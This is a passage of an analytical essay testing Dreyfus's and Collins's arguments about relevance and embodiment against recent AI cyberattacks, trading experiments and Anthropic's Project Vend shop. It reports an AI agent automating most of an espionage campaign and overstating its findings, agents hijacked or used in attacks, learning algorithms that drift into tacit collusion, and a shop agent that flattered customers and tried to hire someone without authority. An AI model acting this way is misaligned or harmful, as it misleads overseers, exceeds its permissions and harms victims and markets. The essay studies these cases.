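Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to go from examining a system to attacking it.

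Claude often overstated its findings. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Anthropic thought this was still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to check everything.

The two mistakes are of different kinds. Whether a password works is a formal question, and the agent could have answered it by trying the password. But to judge whether a document is a discovery, the agent has to know what is already public and what the people who ordered the espionage want to find out. A government ministry's network may hold millions of files, nearly all of them genuine but useless to a spy. The agent doesn't get the clear signal of success that Chismon describes when it opens an important one, so the attacker also has a relevance problem.

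*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) examines the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which most people attribute to the United States and Israel. The attackers needed detailed intelligence about that particular plant, engineers who understood its centrifuges, and an organisation able to keep the work secret and coordinated for years. The attack delayed the programme somewhat. Lindsay's conclusion was nearly the opposite of the common view that Stuxnet proved software lets the weak hurt the strong with few resources.

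In *No Shortcuts*, Max Smeets (2022) asked why so few of the states that announced military cyber units had done much with them. He thought commentators paid too much attention to exploits, the programs that take advantage of flaws, and too little to people and organisation. Besides hackers, a cyber force needs analysts who know the target, linguists, lawyers, and managers who can get them to work together.

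Avi Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) applied this kind of reasoning to AI itself in *Prediction and Judgment*. They argued that AI makes prediction easier, which makes the things used alongside it more valuable. These include judgment, by which they meant deciding what matters and what an outcome is worth. On this view, better AI would make human institutions more important in conflict.

All three works are older than the agents in the espionage campaign, and some of what they describe may be easier to automate than it seemed when they were written. An intruder can learn a good deal about how a company works by reading its email, and a language model can read it quickly. Exploits are also much cheaper than they were when Smeets wrote. The remaining argument is that somebody has to want something specific from a particular victim and be able to recognise it.

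The largest theft of 2026 fits this well. In late October, hackers took about 6.3 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

The AI tool used in the theft belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that this was the only new thing about the theft and that none of the other steps had needed AI. A sham job interview works because people trust a prospective employer and want a better job. The thieves had to understand this, and also how one company handled its money. But a sum of cryptocurrency needs no interpretation once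 someone controls it, and it is easy to recognise as worth stealing.

### Familiar weaknesses

Cheap AI agents increased the number of attacks in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that organisation and knowledge of the target are not always the bottleneck. On November 24 the NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that attacks using AI had shown "a marked rise" since September and had hit organisations in several sectors. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) identified the most prominent tool as Artex, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

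Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the NCSC's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents used common tools. The agents made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. They went through an organisation's internet-facing systems one after another, and where they succeeded, they knocked out services or gave the attacker a foothold. Sometimes a person then took over. The activity was easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. It thought that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

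The security analyst Adrian Sanabria had explained in September why attackers would behave like this. He wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag challenges, because criminals want money, not a test of their skill. They were still making good money from flaws that were years old, and he had seen no increase in the use of previously unknown ones. A harmful attack may therefore require far less than the models can do.

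This makes Lindsay and Smeets's arguments less reassuring but does not refute them, since they were writing mostly about states with particular aims. The NCSC also expects, in its annual review, that AI will leave hostile actors' goals largely unchanged. A spy who wants one ministry's plans for a trade negotiation has to understand that ministry. A criminal who will accept any company with a forgotten password can have the agent try them all and see which attempts succeed, since he loses almost nothing when one fails. He also doesn't have to work out which files matter, because the company already knows which ones it cannot do without.

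The agents in the autumn attacks ran mostly on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or on illegally resold access to other companies' models. One attempt at AISI's 32-step network, using the full 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek did not get nearly as far. In the summer, AISI found that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones on security tasks.

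A week after calling the attacks familiar, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its two statements are about different models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and if the gap AISI measured holds, an open model could match it between March and June 2027. AISI does not assume the gap will hold, and warned that its figures cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

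## Are financial markets a formal domain?

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that someone betting on a horse can usually consider only its age, jockey and past performance, and that a program limited to those facts might do better than an average handicapper, a person who rates horses' chances. But he added that the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and that such facts occasionally decide the race. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* recounts Marvin Minsky's reply that programmers can include such factors too, though this still leaves out any factors nobody thought of.

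A program can get some information second-hand. William Benter, who made a fortune using a computer to bet on Hong Kong horse races, reported in 1994 that his program's estimates improved when it combined them with the public's odds. If people who have heard about a quarrel between a jockey and an owner bet on other horses, the odds change, and the program can use the new odds without knowing about the quarrel. Prices in financial markets reflect other people's knowledge in the same way.

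Dreyfus also mentioned programs that simulated investment banking procedures. He thought they showed only that the procedures were routine enough to write down, and that they didn't explain the intelligence people needed to discover the rules or apply them well. He was happy to let a machine work out the details of an investment once a person had structured the problem.

### One order

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which people are currently willing to buy and sell. Suppose the book for one company's shares holds three bids and three offers:

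| Bids (to buy) | Offers (to sell) |
|---|---|
| 300 shares at $9.99 | 200 shares at $10.01 |
| 500 shares at $9.98 | 300 shares at $10.02 |
| 400 shares at $9.97 | 600 shares at $10.04 |

Suppose sellers are offering 200 shares of a stock at $10.01 and 300 at $10.02, and a trader sends an order to buy 400 for no more than $10.02 each. Most stock exchanges fill the orders with the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. The trader therefore buys 200 shares at $10.01 and 200 at $10.02, for $4,006 in all, and 100 shares remain on offer at $10.02. With a limit of $10.01, the trader would have bought only 200 shares, and the order for the other 200 would have become the highest bid.

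Any computer that applies these rules to these orders will produce the same trades. Of Dreyfus's four areas, this belongs in the simple-formal one.

The rules don't determine whether to send the order. An average price of $10.015 is a bargain if the company is about to win a large contract but too high if its main factory has just flooded, and the order book shows neither fact. Other traders who see the order may also suspect that the buyer has heard about a contract and withdraw their offers, which would make the next 400 shares more expensive.

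The order book also doesn't show whether a trader wants an order to be filled. In spoofing, a trader places orders he intends to cancel, so that others react to what looks like heavy buying or selling. The exchange handles these orders like anyone else's. US law bans them because of the trader's intention, which isn't recorded in the data.

### What other people expect

In 1936, John Maynard Keynes described a further difficulty by comparing professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. Each competitor therefore ignores his own taste and guesses other people's. But the other competitors are doing the same, so he has to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Similarly, someone who plans to sell a share next month needs to know what buyers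 will think of it then, whatever it is really worth.

The economist Richard Thaler ran a number-guessing contest in the *Financial Times* in 1997. Readers chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner was the one whose number was closest to two-thirds of the average. If people choose at random, the average is 50 and the best choice is 33. If everyone works that out, the best choice is 22, then 15, and so on down to 0. A perfectly logical player who expected the same of everybody else would have chosen 0 and lost, because the average was about 19 and the winning number was 13. The rules were completely explicit, but the best choice depended on how far the other readers would bother to reason.

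In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie showed that theories can change the markets they describe. His main case is a formula that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published in 1973 for pricing options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. When an options exchange opened in Chicago that year, prices often differed considerably from those the formula gave. Black then sold sheets of prices calculated with the formula, and traders used them to find options that looked too cheap or too expensive. Their trading helped bring market prices close to the calculated ones.

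That agreement weakened after October 19, 1987, when US share prices fell more than 20 percent in a day. Investors had been using portfolio insurance, a technique from the same body of theory, which required them to sell more as prices fell. The technique works for one investor if the market can easily absorb the sales, but when many investors used it at once, their selling pushed prices down further. Since then, options that protect against a crash have cost more than the original formula implies. A trader's model can stop being accurate because other traders have adopted it, whereas the model that Smith's radar designers built, which left out the moon, had no effect on when the moon rose.

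### Twenty minutes in May

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell 5 or 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the two main US market regulators, published a joint report that September.

They found that at 2:32 in the afternoon an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are agreements whose value follows a share index. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume,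 so the program sold faster.

It finished in about 20 minutes. The same firm had used human traders and several programs that also considered price and time for an earlier sale of similar size, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

The order does not fully explain the crash. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the crash had no single cause, since bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day and sellers were already struggling to find buyers. In 2015, US authorities also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing the same futures on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty.

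Bad configuration is enough to explain the selling program's part. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, and a price limit would have protected the firm when buyers were scarce despite the volume. The firm knew how to set up a more careful sale because it had done so before.

A lack of background knowledge explains more of what other firms' computers did. Many were set to stop trading after unusually large price moves so that people could find out what had happened. This was sensible, because market data alone could not show whether the fall was a malfunction or a response to terrible news. But after so many computers stopped trading, few buyers were left. Some shares sold for a penny because the exchanges' computers matched sell orders with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use.

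Those trades were valid under the exchanges' matching rules, but that evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 of them as clearly erroneous. In chess, a checkmate stands even if the losing player made an obvious mistake. Even the most formal part of a market stays formal only while the people who run it accept the results.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had a simpler failure on August 1, 2012. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces it to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had bought or sold, and did not retest the function.

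In July 2012 Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors. Its programmers reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new software to seven servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. Turning the flag on now activated the new software on seven servers, but on the eighth it still activated Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

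When the market opened, the eighth server sent orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's systems held all the information needed to prevent this. Another part of the order system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but did not pass this on. Before the market opened, staff had received 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", which they generally did not read because nobody had designed them as alerts. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. A program that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones would have caught the fault without any knowledge of finance.

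Knight's staff had plenty of background knowledge, but it helped them very little. Senior staff saw the large positions as soon as the market opened but could not quickly find their source. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). That rule requires automatic limits and regular reviews, which would have worked here because the failure was in how people had configured the machines.

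### Algorithms that learn to hold back

The programs in both failures followed fixed instructions. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies programs that learn, using a simulated market. In each round, two trading algorithms receive the true value of an asset and choose how much to trade. Other simulated traders buy and sell at random, some investors respond only to price, and a market maker sets the price.

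The algorithms use Q-learning, which keeps a score for every action in every situation. After taking action x in situation s, an algorithm updates the score as follows:

Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) Q(s, x) + α [π + ρ max Q(s′, x′)]

Here π is the profit just made, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is the best score available there. In the main experiments α was 0.01, so each new result changed a score only slightly, and ρ was 0.95, so future profits counted nearly as much as present ones. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values for the asset and 15 trade sizes, each algorithm had 46,500 scores to learn. The algorithms had no information about who else was trading.

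If the two algorithms competed fully, each would trade heavily on its information, and the price would move until little profit was left. A cartel would trade less and earn more. Across 1,000 runs of each experiment, average profits settled between these two levels, although the algorithms could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. In the first, there was little random trading and many investors responded only to price, so the last price showed fairly clearly whether anyone had traded heavily. The algorithms learned to hold back after a moderate price movement and to trade heavily after a large one. The heavy trading in effect punished any algorithm that had not held back.

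In noisier markets, the algorithms held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If an algorithm buys heavily when the random traders happen to buy too, the price jumps, the algorithm loses money, and its score for heavy buying falls so far that it rarely tries it again. If the random traders happen to sell instead, the algorithm makes a large profit and the score rises too high. But it then keeps buying heavily, and later results correct the score, so only the bad luck has a lasting effect. This "artificial stupidity", as Dou and colleagues call it, made prices less informative and trading more expensive for others, as the first mechanism did.

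Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion requires a secret agreement, and these algorithms had none. That is a fair point about the word and may matter in court, but other traders still get worse prices.

The result is evidence that programs can distort a market without understanding what a market is. It is weaker evidence about real trading, since the simulation is a micro-world. The algorithms received the asset's true value in every round, which a real trader needs judgment to estimate. They also needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds for their behavior to stabilize. At one round a second, that is between eight months and nearly 1,600 years. The rules of the simulated market never changed during that time.

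### Language models with money

Language models can read the news, so they at least have access to facts outside the order book. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the company Nof1 described the aim of a contest called Alpha Arena, which was to find out whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. Six models each got $10,000 and the same instructions, and traded cryptocurrencies for just over a fortnight. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the balances on November 3, 2025, to which the table adds an account that did nothing:

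| Trader | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Cash | $10,000 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The six models together lost about 30 percent of their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that three of the losing models often bet on falling prices, while Claude rarely did. It puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at 63 percent.

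Two weeks is too short to show which model trades best. Let μ be a trader's average yearly return above cash, and σ the usual size of the yearly swings around it. Over T years, the gain from skill grows in proportion to T and the swings from luck grow in proportion to √T, so the ratio of skill to luck is (μ/σ)√T. Many professionals would be pleased with a μ/σ of 1, but even then the expected gain would take four years to reach twice the usual swing, a common standard of evidence. Over 16 days the ratio is only about 0.2, and a trader this good would lose money about 42 percent of the time.

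Luck could easily have decided whether a model made or lost money. The size of the losses is more informative, since a trader cannot lose half an account in two weeks without taking very large risks.

The University of Hong Kong (HKU) ran a longer test, announced in July in *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes agents based on ten model families trading currencies under identical conditions. After six weeks, Qwen, Kimi and Seed were ahead, GPT and GLM had roughly broken even, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had larger losses. Qwen did well in both contests, but DeepSeek fell from second place to the losing group. Over six weeks, the excellent trader would still lose money more than a third of the time, and all the agents traded through the same single stretch of market history.

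Researchers can't easily make up for this with old data. A model asked how it would have traded in March 2020 has already learned what happened then from its training text (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Live contests avoid that problem, but they tend to be brief, perhaps because the models mostly lose money. Many organisers also have other products to promote.

Trading gives a model much poorer feedback than chess or mathematics, even though a program can calculate the profit, because a good decision often loses money. The exception is trading that repeats thousands of times a day, where luck averages out quickly. Virtu Financial, whose computers continuously offer to buy and sell at slightly different prices, reported in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. Most of the facts that matter to that business are in the order books.

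People mostly lose money trading too, so the models' losses don't show that they lacked a human sense of relevance. Brad Barber and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of day traders in Taiwan could reliably make a profit after fees. A trader has to be better than whoever is on the other side of the trade, so even very good judgment earns nothing if everyone else has it.

### The office shop

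Running a shop is a better test of ordinary commercial sense, since most competent people could do it without losing money. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from the company Andon Labs filled the shelves.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an AI agent running a shop lost money and missed chances to make it. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff refrigerator next to the shop had the same drink for free. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although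 they were nearly all of its customers. After an employee questioned this, the agent announced that it would end the discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

Customers had told the agent the relevant fact in both the free Coke and discount cases. It repeated their point about the discount and called it excellent, but this had no lasting effect on its prices. An employee who behaved like that would seem not to care whether the shop survived.

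In December 2025, a second *Project Vend* report from Anthropic covered a later phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, had better research tools, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the new agent approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also got a subtraction wrong by about $64 in a message urging financial discipline. Anthropic thought the business might have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, and gave more of the credit to the compulsory checks. Dreyfus would have recognised that people had worked out what a shopkeeper needs to look at, and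 that the shopkeeping agent followed their procedure.

Some mistakes continued. An employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to sign until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Few human shopkeepers would have known that either. But when a customer reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire him as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum.

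Anthropic suspects that much of this came from training models to be helpful, which led them to run a business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The experiment can't distinguish that explanation from the models lacking a sense of what matters. No human ran the shop for comparison, and the models, tools and instructions all changed during the experiment. The employees had also tired of trying to trick the agent. When Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try, they found new ways to get things for free.

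### What regulators worry about

Central banks are more concerned about many agents doing the same thing than about whether one agent trades well. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned that trading programs might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, without anyone at their firms intending it. That October the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI.

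The warnings became more frequent in 2026. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that AI agents reacting in unison could make markets more volatile and might require new rules (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, added in November that agents might collude and that buyers and sellers could become scarce (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month also examined how agents at different institutions might affect one another (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

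EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) describes similar concerns in the United States. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said traders might come to rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. Suppose each of ten funds has a 10 percent chance of selling in response to some piece of news. If they decide independently, all ten will sell together once in ten billion cases, but if they all follow the same model, they will do so once in ten. Prices would collapse even if each decision to sell were reasonable.

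Barr also warned that agents could move deposits out of a bank faster than it could respond. Human depositors can already withdraw money quickly. In March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and the bank failed. As in Keynes's competition, depositors had good reason to do what they expected others to do.

These are warnings about what might happen, and regulators do not all rank the risks the same way. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board and two North American regulators were worried about high share prices, borrowing by small investors and weak cybersecurity. Those prices could fall if people changed their minds about AI, even if no AI agent placed a trade.

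The Bank of England is exploring "kill switches" for trading systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A simple automatic stop would have saved Knight most of its money. One also helped in the 2010 Flash Crash, when the futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Switching off many firms' agents at once is harder to get right, because it could remove the remaining buyers. Someone would also have to decide within minutes whether a fall was a malfunction or a sensible response to news, whereas regulators' staff took almost five months to publish their explanation of the Flash Crash.

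## Must a sense of what matters come from a body?

The agent that ran Anthropic's office shop agreed with a customer that its discounts made little sense, then offered them again within days. It had the relevant fact but gave it no weight. Dreyfus's account of what gives facts their weight for people begins with the body.

### The field before the facts

In his 1972 book, Dreyfus argued that people do not first take in facts and then decide which ones matter. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Someone who reaches for water and gets a mouthful of milk tastes neither for a moment, and can tell whether the milk is sour only after he recognises it as milk. In both cases, what a person takes the whole to be determines what he takes the details to be. The drinker tries "milk" and not "gasoline" because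 he is having a meal, which leads him to expect certain things.

Following Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus located these expectations in the body rather than in rules or stored descriptions. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly until the body takes over and the driving becomes smooth. Dreyfus thought that bodily skills had features no program had. Their expectations are partly open. When we see the front of a house, for example, we expect it to have some sort of back. They concern the whole and give the parts their meaning, as a rhythm gives meaning to its beats. They also carry over from one sense or limb to another, so a person can recognise a rough surface by hand, foot or eye.

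Dreyfus held that a person's needs and interests direct these skills, so that some things attract him, others repel him, and most never occur to him. He took two examples from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A man among thugs sees the bulge in a pocket as a threat, without first noticing a bulge and then working out what it might mean. A handicapper trying to pick a winner reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother has died and immediately sees that this could affect the race. A program would have to retrieve that fact along with everything else about the jockey, including a second cousin's election as dogcatcher, and test whether each item matters to the result.

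Dreyfus tied this argument to particular tasks, so we can test it. One was speech recognition. He pointed out that people hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. Machines at the time could distinguish 20 to 100 sound patterns, and he thought further progress was unlikely because the processing involved was "possible only for embodied beings". Phones now transcribe the speech of strangers. He was right that the task requires context, which their software relies on heavily, but wrong that only a body could supply it.

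Dreyfus also wrote that a computer must take up each piece of information explicitly or not at all. Language models do something in between. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, then repeatedly adjusts each list by mixing in information from earlier words. The weight that word i gives to word j is

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),

where sᵢⱼ is a score that the model calculates from the two lists, using numerical settings it acquired in training. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, they get weights of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. In Bar-Hillel's "The box was in the pen", earlier words about a child and his toys therefore change how the model represents "pen", and nobody has to write a rule for it.

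This makes the relevance problem much easier for anything already in the text the model is processing. It does not help with a lawyer's letter that an agent has not opened, because the letter gets no weight.

### Three sources in one classroom

Dreyfus returned to the subject 35 years later in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian* (2007), where he praised the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on how rabbits learn smells. When a hungry rabbit sniffs around and finds a carrot, connections in the part of its brain that handles smell strengthen according to how well the carrot met its need. The next time it smells a carrot, that whole region settles into a pattern of activity, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The pattern reflects what the smell means to the rabbit and not just its chemistry, so the rabbit doesn't have to search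 a list of facts about carrots. Learning a new smell slightly changes the patterns for all the others.

Freeman had programmed a model of this process on a computer, which Dreyfus did not object to. In a footnote, he added that Freeman's account needed a form of reinforcement learning, in which an animal slowly learns which movements lead to a reward and how much reward to expect. The simulated traders that learned to hold back used a related method. So by 2007 Dreyfus accepted that a machine might learn through practice what is significant, but he doubted that it could learn what is significant to people. For that, he wrote, it would need "a model of a body very much like ours", with our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background, and he thought there was no chance of anyone building one.

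Those requirements combine three things that don't have to occur together. In another of his examples, people in a classroom learn to ignore most of what is in it, such as chalk dust in the corners, but they pay attention to the marks on the blackboard and open the windows when it gets too warm.

| Source of relevance | In the classroom | What a language model has |
|---|---|---|
| A living body with needs | Feeling too warm makes people open a window | Descriptions by people who have felt too warm |
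| Upbringing in a culture | Marks on the blackboard count, and marks on a desk do not | Text written by members of many cultures |
| Practice in a setting | People stop noticing the dust | Training and repeated attempts, sometimes with notes |

Dreyfus kept bodily needs, culture and practice together because he saw no sharp boundary between nature and culture in people. In 1972 he argued that culture can reshape even instinctive needs. Even if he was right about people, it does not follow that a machine needs all three. He had similarly inferred what chess requires from how people play it, and AlphaZero showed that this inference was unreliable. The coding agent in *PRAXIS* had a great deal of human text and no bodily needs, and it completed more tasks after practising inside a project.

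### Upbringing without much of a body

The sociologist Harry Collins agrees with Dreyfus that people rely on know-how they cannot fully put into words, but disagrees about where they get it. The title of his review of Dreyfus, *Embedded or embodied?* (1996), refers to the two possible sources, living in a society and having a body. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* (2007), he wrote that the crucial element in intelligence is "socialisation rather than embodiment".

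In *The New Orthodoxy*, Collins used cycling to explain the difference. Balancing on a bicycle is hard to describe, but engineers have built a machine that does it with gyroscopes and feedback. Riding in traffic, however, depends on conventions that differ between, for example, China and the United States. Collins compared a salute, which is the same movement every time, with a greeting, which would stop working as a greeting if it never varied. He saw no foreseeable way for a machine to learn things of the second kind, including how to ride in traffic. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through several cities, so he was too pessimistic about traffic at least.

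Collins accepted that human language reflects the kind of body humans have, but he argued that an individual can learn the language with much less of a body than most people have. He compared such a person to a rabbit that has lost two legs. The rabbit will probably die soon, but it can still father perfectly formed young because its injuries are not inherited. Similarly, he thought, a person's disabilities need not show in the language they speak.

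Collins and his colleagues tested this by having judges question people and try to tell who had real experience of a subject. Colour-blind people passed as people with normal colour vision because they had spent their lives among others who talked about colour. Collins himself passed as a gravitational-wave physicist when physicists asked the questions. He also cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind from birth and had never used her hands but spoke fluently about a world she knew largely from conversation and books people read to her. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had feelings and a body that could move through the world.

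That reply is fair, since everyone in these tests had a body. Collins admitted that how little body is enough "is still being worked out". But the tests count against the idea that a person needs the matching bodily experience to understand each subject, since someone who has never seen red can learn when red matters.

Dreyfus also objected that a person who has learned how surgeons talk does not understand surgery unless he can tell thousands of different cuts apart. This is a serious problem for Collins in surgery, because his tests measured only talk. It is less serious on a computer, where an AI agent acts by writing commands and a correct command has the same effect whoever writes it. Talking well is therefore much closer to acting well on a computer than in an operating theatre.

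In *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, Selinger (2008) argued that Dreyfus never meant to criticise all possible forms of AI. If Selinger is right, Dreyfus may offer little support for applying premise 3 of the embodiment argument (that a sense of relevance comes from embodied life) to language models. Collins replied that in that case he and Dreyfus disagreed less than he had thought, but that Dreyfus often wrote as if he meant all machines. Dreyfus's 2007 paper supports Collins's reading, because in it Dreyfus says that even a program based on Freeman's work, which is nothing like symbolic AI, would need a humanlike body.

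### What language models miss

Language models have partly changed Collins's view of machines. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) granted that they go through something much closer to human socialisation than earlier programs did. He thought they still lacked primary socialisation, the early years in a family when a child learns to speak and begins to learn right from wrong. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong title and date, one apparently did not exist, and two had titles adapted from other people's books. Collins concluded that the model could not tell truth from falsehood and had no moral sense to make it care about the difference.

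In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that scientists learn to judge which papers to take seriously mostly by talking with other specialists, and that language models have no access to those conversations. Collins had once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that challenged the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but none planned to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's papers mostly cited one another, and they recognised the paper as a "typical cranky anti-relativity paper".

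Collins and Thorne explain some of the models' successes in a similar way. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a variant of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. Later models solved it. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had either written about the variant in the meantime or corrected the models by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning. They then invented a new variant, on which models and people gave very different answers, and predicted that the models would soon catch up in the same way.

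This explanation is hard to test because any failure by a model can be attributed to a lack of understanding, and any success to people having supplied the answer. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are a better test because nobody had written them before. Collins and Thorne could accept even these, since they allow that machines may contribute to research in fields where specialists agree so fully on methods that the work consists of solving set puzzles. Their account is more convincing for judgments like the one about the detector paper.

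It also fits the trouble that AI agents have inside companies, where developers pass on some of what they know by word of mouth. But this trouble could lessen. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who already know each other as a continuation of their conversation, so an agent that can read a company's messages has access to part of what a new employee would overhear, though not to what people say in person.

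### Software as a place to practise

The third source, practice, requires a setting in which actions have real results. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that AI research should be based on mobile robots. He wanted his robots to keep checking their sensors instead of relying on an internal description of their surroundings, which would soon be out of date. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for this research. He proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for agents, where experiments were cheap and researchers could study planning without first solving vision and movement.

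Etzioni's group at the University of Washington was building a software robot, or softbot, for the Unix operating system. The softbot had to plan with incomplete information and alternate between planning and acting. An agent looking for a file, for example, cannot plan every step in advance because it does not know what the directories contain until it looks.

Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, described several programs of this kind. One of them, Sumpy, moved through a Unix file system, compressing some files, backing up others and going to sleep when the system was busy. It sensed its surroundings by running commands such as the one that lists a directory's contents. Another, Virtual Mattie, corresponded with seminar organisers by email and sent out announcements. Franklin held that programs like these need no physical body to be intelligent, but they do need built-in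 drives and must be coupled to their environment, meaning that they can sense what is relevant to their needs and act to meet them. Like Brooks, he recommended checking the environment often rather than keeping a detailed model of it.

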